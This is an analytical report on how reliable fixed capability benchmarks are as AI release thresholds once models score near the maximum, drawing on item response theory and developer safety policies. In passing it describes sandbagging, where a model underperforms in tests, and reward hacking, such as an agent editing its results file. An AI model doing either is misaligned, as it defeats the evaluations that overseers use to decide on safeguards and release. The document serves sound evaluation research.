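# How reliable fixed capability tests are as AI release thresholds once models score near the maximum

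## How a fixed test becomes a release threshold

The largest AI developers test each new model before release for a few abilities that could contribute to mass harm: helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research faster than people can supervise it. If a model is too capable in one of these areas, the developer's published policy calls for stronger safeguards or for not releasing the model. Much of the evidence comes from fixed tests, which stay the same from one model to the next. These tests are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but the best models now score close to the maximum on many of them.

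A fixed-item test is a set of questions or tasks, called items. Testers decide the items and how to score them before any model takes the test, then reuse them from model to model. In a multiple-choice set, a program compares the model's chosen option with an answer key. In a task suite, the model acts as an agent, working through many steps with tools such as a command line, and a grader, usually another program, checks the result.

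A few of these tests recur in release decisions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) launched with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical troubleshooting in virology labs. LAB-Bench covers everyday biology research skills, such as finding the error in a written lab procedure. Cybench is a set of hacking-competition tasks in which an agent must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AI-research task suites such as RE-Bench and MLE-bench give an agent machine-learning problems and score its solutions.

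Developers also have slower ways to gather evidence. In red-teaming, experts probe a model by hand. An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model's help.

### Thresholds in policies and scores on tests

A capability threshold is the level of real-world ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or no release. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No multiple-choice test measures this ability, so the developer picks a test score, called the cut-off, to stand for the capability threshold or give early warning of it. Choosing the cut-off takes judgement, and a mistake affects every later step.

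OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests with cut-off scores fixed beforehand, which OpenAI calls "indicative thresholds". The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If no test reaches its cut-off, the group may conclude from the scores alone that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. If a test does reach its cut-off, the group weighs that score with other evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*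 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic stopped naming the deciding tests in advance in October 2024. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons: predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In their place the company had to argue, model by model, that the threshold was still some way off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out what that argument had to contain, and adds a default: if the company could not make the case, it would act as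 though the model had crossed the threshold. (The 2026 policy keeps the thresholds but moves away from this rule-out language.)

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one. The cut-off score is therefore deliberately set below the capability threshold. If a model reached the cut-off before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other measures, such as a more precise early warning test. Google DeepMind (2025) described broader assessments built on these tests, and in April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas.

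### The rule-out argument

The reasoning that links a low score to a release is simple enough that developers often leave it unstated. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that the companies implicitly rely on low scores to justify safety. A model that fails a biology quiz, the thought goes, can hardly help build a weapon. Written out, the argument has four premises:

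1. The harm requires a certain ability, A.
2. The test measures A, so a model with A would reach the cut-off score.
3. The testers drew out the best performance the model can give.
4. The model scored below the cut-off.

It follows that the model lacks A and so cannot supply what the harm requires. A test used this way is a rule-out test. "Passing" one is the worrying result, although the word usually describes a good one.

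Anthropic's 2025 policy required evidence on nearly the same points. The company had to map the likely routes to harm and show that it had missed no important ones. It had to check that low scores came from the model's limits rather than from faults in the test, and that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get better results. It also had to forecast informally how much scores might rise before the next full round of testing, since a model that fails today may pass in three months with better tools.

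Each known problem with fixed-item tests undermines a particular premise. The premise that the harm requires A depends on how testers expect an attack to go. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, and that a model trained on very different material from a human expert may open a route nobody considered. Even a perfectly built test of A would not protect against an attack that used a route requiring a different ability.

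Most of the problems described in later sections concern the claim that the test measures A. An item artefact is a feature of an item or its grader that lets a solver score without having the ability, such as a correct option that is regularly longer than the wrong ones. Researchers look for artefacts like this with a choice-only test, which shows the model the answer options but not the question. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended, as when an agent edits the file that holds its results.

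All three faults raise scores. They can let a model without A pass, but they don't cause a model with A to fail, so a low score on a leaky test is still evidence that the model lacks A. Wrong answer keys and broken graders lower scores by marking good work as bad, which can keep a capable model below the cut-off.

Test writers also leave out some hazardous knowledge deliberately. The WMDP questions cover knowledge that is close to or part of hazardous knowledge, and the Center for AI Safety kept the items that experts judged most hazardous out of the public set. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that inferring dangerous knowledge from a WMDP score requires assuming that the two are correlated.

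Weak prompting undermines the claim that a test shows a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. To limit this error, developers test a version of the model without its trained refusals (a "helpful-only" model) and give it good tools. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies commonly say in their policies that they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

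Training might also lead a model to perform worse in tests than in use, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI proposes either testing in a way that overcomes the effect or using a cautious upper estimate of the true score. Further training on the task can reveal a hidden ability when there are good examples to train on. Barnett and Thiergart object that no such examples exist for skills beyond the human level or for kinds of attack nobody has discovered yet.

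They conclude more broadly that tests set lower bounds on ability, never upper bounds. Taken strictly, this would defeat every argument that uses tests to rule out an ability. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, because the testers need only find more than an attacker would, not everything the model could ever do. Ruling out misuse therefore depends on the company's testers being better than its adversaries, which is harder to count on if someone steals the model or the company publishes it for anyone to modify. In its framework, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound, yet it lets low scores support a finding that the model is below High. These positions are consistent only if the cut-off leaves a wide margin for whatever the testers missed.

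### Why a pass does not prove danger

The argument assumes that a model without A cannot cause the harm and that a model with A would pass the test. If both are true, a model that fails cannot cause the harm, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, states that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached."

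A model that passes a test may still not be dangerous, for two reasons. It may have passed through artefacts, contamination or reward hacking, without having the capability the test is meant to measure. Or it may have the capability, but the harm also requires other things. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. On that view, a tester has to specify who the actor is, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which physical obstacles remain. For example, the same answer about laboratory technique may be of little use to a specialist or to a novice with no laboratory.

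A developer that wants to say a model *is* dangerous therefore needs rule-in evidence, meaning evidence that the model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy made this distinction for AI research. The company would rule out both of its thresholds in that area if a model failed a much easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model passed, Anthropic would not conclude that it had crossed either threshold, but would begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

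OpenAI went through both stages publicly in 2026 with a model called Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack. On September 1, after more tests and more evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model meets the Critical threshold. For just over three weeks, then, the company could not rule out Critical ability but had not yet concluded that the model had it.

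Policies can still require safeguards in that in-between state. Anthropic's 2025 default did so, and OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. This is cautious, but it means a flawed test can lead to safeguards that a model does not need.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a test of 100 questions on diagnosing failed laboratory experiments. Human specialists average about 60, so the developer sets the cut-off there. Before testing a new model, the developer thinks there is a one in five chance that the model has a specialist's skill. Suppose also that a skilled model reaches the cut-off 95% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time.

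Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the skill, and 190 of those would pass. Of the 800 without it, 80 would pass. Only 10 of the 730 models that fail would have the skill, or about 1%, compared with 190 of the 270 that pass, or about 70%. The table repeats the calculation for a test whose answers have leaked and for a test run with poor prompting.

| Condition of the test | Skilled models that pass | Unskilled models that pass | Chance of skill after a fail | Chance of skill after a pass |
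|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| Answers leaked | 95% | 70% | 4% | 25% |
| Poor prompting | 50% | 10% | 12% | 56% |

If the answers have leaked, a pass is nearly worthless, because it raises the chance that the model has the skill only from 20% to 25%. A fail is still fairly reassuring, but far fewer models fail. Poor prompting makes a fail less reassuring, because a model that fails is then about nine times as likely to have the skill as one that fails a sound test. Even the 70% in the top row is the chance that the model has a skill in diagnosis, which is not the same as the chance that it could help someone do harm.

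### Reliability and validity

A score can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is whether the score would repeat on a second run or on a fresh batch of similar items. Validity is the degree to which the score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The leaked test in the example could be very reliable. A model that had memorised the answers might score 88, 87 and 88 on three runs, and a developer who checked only for consistency would find nothing wrong.

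Poor reliability matters most close to the cut-off. If a model can answer 60% of all questions of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of 100 will usually fall within about 10 points of 60. With 40 questions, the range is about 15 points either way. A score of 55 against a cut-off of 60 is therefore weak evidence that the model's ability is below the cut-off. Adding questions would make the score more reliable, but it would not make the test more valid if the new questions contained the same giveaway clues.

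Validity also depends on how someone uses the score. A result on LAB-Bench may be good evidence that a model can spot mistakes in a written procedure but poor evidence that it could guide a beginner through the lab work.

Every test has a ceiling, the highest score it can yield in practice, which is often below 100% because some answer keys or graders are wrong. In saturation, the best models score near the ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. In stagnation, they are equally hard to tell apart but have not reached the ceiling. Researchers can use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place solvers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, to estimate how well a test still distinguishes solvers at a given level of ability.

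A rule-out test usually stops being able to rule out a capability well before saturation, because developers tend to put the cut-off below the maximum score. In the invented example, a model that scores 65 has already reached that point, with 35 points left on the scale. Those points can still show whether the next model is stronger. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could skip the full assessment if a new model was not "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, and it judged this partly by automated tests. On a saturated test, a much stronger model and a slightly stronger one get the same score. Even then, six months of accumulated improvements in training and prompting would trigger a full assessment under Anthropic's policy, regardless of the scores.

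## What measurement theory says about scores near the maximum

Near the maximum score, a large gain in ability adds only a few points, even if every question is sound and no answers have leaked. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, lets a tester calculate how much precision the test loses there.

### The one-parameter model

The simplest version of the theory is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960. It gives each solver one number, ability, and each item one number, difficulty. The chance P that the solver answers correctly depends only on the gap between the two:

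P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so P rises to 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points to the expected score and the fourth adds only 3.

How precisely a test measures ability depends on the slope of this curve and on the random error in the score. The slope is P(1−P), which is 0.25 at 50% correct and about 0.02 at 98%. On n equally hard items, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its chance deviations) is √(P(1−P)/n). Dividing this by the slope converts it into an error in ability:

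Standard error of ability = 1 / √(n × P(1−P))

Each item therefore adds P(1−P), which statisticians call the item's information, to the total under the root. Chang and Ying (2009) show in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* that an item's information peaks at 1/4, where its difficulty matches the solver's ability. Information still adds up when items differ in difficulty, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total (*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, 2026).

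Near the maximum score, estimates of ability become less precise even though the score's standard error shrinks. On a 200-item test, the standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points at 50% correct to 1 point at 98%. But the slope of expected score against ability falls faster, so the smaller error in the score corresponds to a larger error in estimated ability.

### A test of 200 equally hard items

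The table applies the formula to a test of 200 equally difficult items. The last column shows how many such items are needed to match the test's precision at 50%.

| Items correct | Ability above item difficulty | Information per item | Standard error of ability | Items for an error of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 200 |
| 72% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 | about 250 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.24 | about 560 |
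| 95% | 2.94 | 0.048 | 0.32 | about 1,050 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.020 | 0.51 | about 2,550 |

Two models that score 50% and 72% differ by 0.95 units of ability, and so do two models that score 95% and 98%. On a 200-item test, the first pair differs by 44 items and the second by only 6. The 44-item gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-item gap is only 1.6 times its standard error, below the 2 or so that researchers usually require, so a developer would have to treat the two high-scoring models as tied.

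Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that a large share of benchmark items carry almost no information about a given model, and that the problem is worst for the weakest and strongest models.

Items also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, but the one-parameter model treats it as equal for all items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which cover refusals and truthfulness rather than dangerous skills. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

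An item with discrimination a has information a²P(1−P), which still falls towards zero as P nears 100%. Information falls faster for items with higher discrimination. An item with a discrimination of 2 is four times as informative as one with a discrimination of 1 when the solver's ability matches the items' difficulty, but less than a quarter as informative when the solver's ability is three units higher.

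Describing a model's ability with a single number is also a simplification, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) acknowledges that the assumption never holds exactly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for items that suit some models better than others. Two models that each score 95% on 200 items may miss a different ten. If the ten that one model misses test the step that an attacker most needs help with, the equal scores hide a difference in how much the models could help that attacker.

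### What a perfect score proves

If an AI model answers all 35 questions on a test correctly, its ability has no finite estimate under the Rasch model, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. Chang and Ying's method produces an estimate only after at least one right answer and one wrong one.

A perfect score sets a lower bound on the model's true success rate. If that rate is p on questions of this kind, the chance of 35 correct answers in a row is p^35, which drops to 5% when p is 0.05^(1/35), or 0.918. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 92%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the equivalent formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For samples above 30, the "rule of three" in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* estimates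 the maximum failure rate as 3 divided by the number of cases. Here that gives 8.6%, close to the exact 8.2%.

There is no matching upper bound. A model with a true rate of 98% would get all 35 right about half the time, and one with a true rate of 99.9% would do so 97% of the time. Those two models are three units apart on the ability scale, about the same distance as between models that score 50% and 95%.

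The usual formula for error bars understates this uncertainty. It calculates the standard error as √(P(1−P)/n), where P is the observed score and n is the number of questions, so a perfect score gets an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real test of 20 tool-use questions. In their simulations of tens of thousands of small tests with known true scores, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the standard interval is least reliable when the test is short and accuracy is high.

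Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one. For 35 out of 35, both run from about 90% to 100%. (They start slightly lower than 92% because they allow for error in both directions.)

All these figures hold only if the questions are independent. If the 35 questions came as seven scenarios with five questions each, and a model got either all five right or all five wrong in each scenario, the test would effectively contain seven observations. The lower bound would fall from 92% to 65%. Bowyer and colleagues found that on grouped questions like these, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width across test sizes.

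### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Suppose that 6 of the 200 items have the wrong answer in the key. A solver who knows every answer will score 194, so the real ceiling is 97%. A model that scores 95% has answered 190 of the 194 sound items correctly, or 98%, and can gain only two more points by answering correctly, not five. A score above 97% would be a bad sign, since the model could reach it only by matching some of the key's wrong answers. It might have guessed them, but it might also have seen the key in training.

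If testers know which items are faulty, they can drop them and lose little precision. They lose more if they know only that each item has, say, a 3% chance of a wrong answer key, because they can't tell which of a strong model's remaining misses are its own mistakes and which are errors in the key. For a model that would answer 98% of sound items correctly, this uncertainty raises the standard error of the ability estimate on 200 items from 0.51 to about 0.8.

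Item response theory can help find faulty test items. Stronger models succeed more often than weaker ones on a sound item, but may do no better on one with a wrong answer key, so that item shows low discrimination. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this theory to choose questions from MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge. Random sets of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while sets chosen for the information they give about a model's ability contained 0.01.

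Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that when a question's wording leaves the answer open, no model can match the answer key every time, however capable it is. Majumdar compared top scores on benchmarks with an index of how closely the leading models' scores cluster. Mathematics benchmarks with closely clustered leaders had top scores near 100%, but top scores on two sets of ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, had levelled off well below that. A plateau at 85% may therefore be the highest score the questions allow, or a better model might still improve on it, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

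### Two ways to use up a test

A developer can no longer use a test to rule out a capability once scores reach the maximum or pass the cut-off. Scores can pass the cut-off while the test still measures well, as in the earlier example of a model that scored 65 against a cut-off of 60.

On the 200-item test, for instance, a model that scored 75% would be more than four standard errors above a cut-off of 60%.

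Exam designers would regard this test as a success. A mastery test, such as a licensing exam, is used to decide whether a person is above or below a cut point. *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) describes a procedure that stops the test as soon as the confidence interval lies entirely on one side of that point, because more questions would not change the verdict. A licensing board can act on either result by granting or refusing the licence, whereas a rule-out test supports a decision only when the model falls below the line.

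Raising the cut-off to 90% would put the model below it again. To justify the change, the developer would need a reason to think that the harm requires more ability than it had assumed, and the new score alone doesn't provide that reason. The test would also be less precise at the higher cut-off. If the cut-off were above the real ceiling, no model could reach it without cheating, and the test would clear every model, including dangerous ones.

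### Where the items must sit

For a cut-off to work, the test needs many items whose difficulty is close to the ability that the cut-off represents. Two 200-item tests can share the same cut-off ability and still differ greatly in how well they enforce it. Suppose a model at that ability correctly answers 50% of the items on a hard test and 95% on an easy one, so the developer sets the cut-off scores at 100 and 190.

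A model half a unit above the cut-off ability should pass both tests, but it falls short less than one time in 1,000 on the hard test and about one time in 20 on the easy test. This is the most important error to avoid in a rule-out test, because it makes a capable model look safe.

Human testing has long followed this principle. Huebner (2012), in *Item Overexposure in Computerized Classification Tests Using Sequential Item Selection*, describes choosing the items with the most information at the cut score as common practice for pass/fail exams. The drawback is that every candidate sees the same few best questions and can share them. AI developers face a similar problem because the items they would most want to reuse would also do the most damage if leaked.

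Designers of mastery tests set an "indifference region" around the cut point, within which they accept that the test may give the wrong result. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated such tests with a real bank of 1,136 exam questions and at most 50 questions per person. A common decision rule, meant to fail 5% of people at the upper edge of the region, failed about 16%. Recalculating the rule's limits through simulation brought the error back to 5%. An AI developer could do the same for its own cut-off before any model takes the test.

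An early warning cut-off needs items with a wider spread of difficulty. If the cut-off sits two units below the capability threshold and all the items cluster around the cut-off, a model at the threshold will answer 88% of them correctly, and each item will give less than half its maximum information. The developer also needs harder items to track a model from the cut-off up to the threshold.

Those harder items are difficult to place because testers estimate an item's difficulty from who has solved it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no model has solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, even though one may be just beyond today's best model and another far out of reach. A developer that wants a cut-off above its current models needs items in this range. It could test them on human experts, but people and models may not find the same things hard.

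When few models are available, it is hard to estimate the difficulty of even the items that models have solved. Thompson estimates that calibrating a human exam takes up to 1,000 people, and few developers have nearly that many comparable models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 items that discriminated best between models. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction raised the figure to 68%.

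Even with perfect calibration, a developer would still have to decide where the cut-off belongs. Thompson notes that this requires a separate standard-setting study. For a dangerous capability, that means judging how much of the tested skill an attacker would need.

### Whether more items would solve the problem

Adding items of the same difficulty makes a test more precise, but only slowly when the items are too easy. At 98% correct, an item gives about a thirteenth of the information that a well-matched item would, so a developer would need roughly 2,550 easy items to equal 200 well-matched ones.

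Expert questions are also expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a contract-reading test with 510 documents that cost an estimated $2 million to build, and they note that MLE-bench, one of the AI-research suites that developers use, has only 75 competitions. Writing thousands of new questions cheaply would probably mean reusing scenarios or templates, so they would provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

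Adding items with the same rate of answer-key errors does not correct a wrong assumption about the highest achievable score. If testers assume that every answer key is right when 1% are wrong, their ability estimate for a model scoring near 98% will be off by roughly half a unit, however many items they add. In the middle of the scale, a one-point error shifts the estimate by only 0.04 units.

On the available evidence, choosing better items works better than adding more. Hofmann and colleagues tested six language models at many stages of their training and scored them all on an ability scale. Scores from 50 items matched to each model's current level fluctuated less between stages than scores from 500 random items, averaging 6.5 against 10.9 on their measure of fluctuation. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, one model's ordinary score stopped rising in the last 30%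 of training, while its estimated ability on selected items continued to climb. The models were small by current standards, and the method can only select items the test already contains, so if the best models answer all of them correctly, someone has to write harder ones.

If a developer's model has already passed the cut-off, adding another 2,000 items of the same kind to the test would only make the developer more certain that the model is above it.

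## Surveys of how often tests reach their ceiling

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) gathered results for 3,765 tests of image and language processing and found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says tests usually take one to three years to saturate.

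These findings depend on what counts as saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that Ott and colleagues gave no numerical definition. Akhtar's team wrote one and applied it to 60 widely used tests of language models.

### How the survey measured saturation

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring and good leaderboard data, mostly ones used in at least five reports, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A group of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties of each test, including its age, size, answer format and known faults.

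In the survey, a test is saturated if the tied models have reached its ceiling and stagnated if they have not. Scores on a stagnated test may spread out again as models improve, according to the survey. In slides for the conference where they presented it, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of a test where stagnation can end.

To measure how tightly the leading models bunch together, the survey uses an index that runs from 0 to 1. It takes the scores of the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, and works out how large the gap between them is compared with chance error:

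SE = √( (s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)) / m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the "effective" number of items, which by default is the square root of the actual number. If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 "high" and one of at least 0.9 "very high". Of the 60 tests, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

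### How much the index depends on its settings

Suppose the best model scores 94% on a test of 400 items and the fifth best scores 91%. By default, the formula treats the 400 items as if there were only 20. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then 8.3 percentage points, R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88, which is high. If all 400 items count, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, R rises to 1.6 and the index drops to 0.07, which is low on the survey's scale.

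The same thing happens with real tests. Akhtar and colleagues work through five cases, and the table also shows each one recalculated with every item counted.

| Test | Items | Gap between first and fifth model | Default index | Index with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (borderline high) |
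| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Almost anyone would call the test saturated, but its saturation index is low when every item is counted. The default setting rates MATH-500 correctly, but it also rates LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as highly saturated, even though a gap of 3.9 points on 1,000 items is unlikely to be chance. The count of 29 would probably be much smaller if every item were counted.

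Neither setting is clearly correct. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the item count so that test size does not dominate the result. Allowing for extra error also makes sense because leaderboards differ in how they prompt and grade models, and items that share a scenario carry less information than independent ones. But treating 400 items as 20 is a severe correction. The formula also treats the two scores as independent. Because the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, it overstates the noise in the gap between them. A better estimate would need each model's answers to each item, or repeated runs, and few test makers publish even basic error estimates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

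The labels can also mislead, because a test can have "low" saturation while its top five models are statistically tied. Under the survey's rule, two scores are statistically alike if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index above about 0.02. At the default setting, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, has "low" saturation even though the gap is 1.23 standard errors.

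A more serious limitation is that the index does not measure how close scores are to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. For the same gap between models, the formula even gives a slightly higher index in the middle of the scale than near the top, because chance error is larger in the middle. On 400 items, a three-point gap gives an index of 0.96 between 50% and 47%, but 0.88 between 94% and 91%. The 29 tests are therefore those on which the leading models score close together, in some cases because they are near the maximum and in others because they have stopped improving below it.

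### Which tests saturate

Akhtar and colleagues tested six ideas about what makes a test saturate sooner.

| Expected to saturate sooner | Number of tests | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests rather than private ones | 52 public, 8 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests rather than multilingual ones | 44 English, 16 multilingual | More saturation in English, but those tests were 16 months older on average |
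| Machine-written tests rather than human-written ones | Not reported by group | Little saturation in machine-written tests so far, but they are new |
| Multiple-choice and similar tests rather than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | More saturation with age; no clear link with use once age is taken into account |
| Tests built from templates rather than varied items | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

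Age and size were the most consistent influences in a statistical model that considered all the properties together. The raw trend with age is weak, however, with 42.9% of tests less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The researchers acknowledge that this trend was not statistically significant. With roughly 20 tests in each of three age groups, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly half the time.

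The combined model explains 88% of the variation in the index, but a model with that many terms can fit 60 tests closely without accurately predicting the result for a new test.

Akhtar and colleagues think age matters because developers repeatedly tune models against the same test and its items leak into training data. That is plausible, but older tests were also written to challenge much weaker models, so they would saturate earlier even without tuning. A single snapshot of the leaderboards isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Older tests have also had more time to collect results, and the top five of 200 models will usually have closer scores than the top five of 20.

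Larger tests have lower index values partly because the index is calculated using test size. If the test in the example had 4,000 items instead of 400, with the same scores of 94% and 91%, its index would fall from 0.88 to 0.66 and its label from high to moderate. Larger tests do measure more precisely, as the standard error formula implies, but the survey can't count their lower index values as a separate finding.

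The result on private tests has attracted the most attention, since keeping items secret is a common defence against leaks. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets first among the measures that do not prevent saturation. Eight private tests are too few to support so firm a conclusion, and the survey could easily have missed a large benefit. Suppose that half of all public tests are saturated and that secrecy halves the rate. A sample of eight private tests would then typically contain two saturated ones. But if secrecy had no effect, a sample of eight would contain two or fewer about one time in seven.

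Secrecy might also be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay saturation, because its main purpose is to stop models from memorising the answers. If models master a private test without memorising it, their scores will bunch near the top just as they would on a leaked test, and the index will be the same. But the developer will have much better reason to trust the scores on the private test.

Expert-written tests showed less saturation than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as tests that have lasted. But the groups differed sharply in age (p = 0.0017), and the small number of tests makes it hard to compare those of similar age. Experts also tend to write harder questions, so the lower saturation may be due more to difficulty than to who wrote the questions.

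Regular updating is no guarantee either. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions over time, and both had high or very high indices.

Forty of the 60 tests had documented faults such as leaked items, wrong labels or biases. These tests were more often saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average. Faults may help models reach high scores, or researchers may have had longer to find faults in the older tests.

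### Biology tests and human experts

The survey's 60 tests do not include WMDP, VCT, LAB-Bench, Cybench, RE-Bench or MLE-bench, the best-known tests used in release decisions. For biology, though, other researchers have compared models with human experts on several of the tests that developers use.

In 2025, Justen tested 27 leading models on eight biology benchmarks. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), several models matched or beat experts on the biology questions in WMDP and in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Epoch AI review *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) combined Justen's data with other published scores. In the combined data, models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023, but by June 2025 they had clearly passed the experts on most of the tests and were approaching the maximum score.

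Ho and Berg also looked at how eight developers tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, and Ho and Berg judged all but VCT to be largely saturated. They found no published biology evaluations from four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Even the other four were difficult to compare, because outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's private test. The public tests allowed that comparison, but most could no longer distinguish between the best models.

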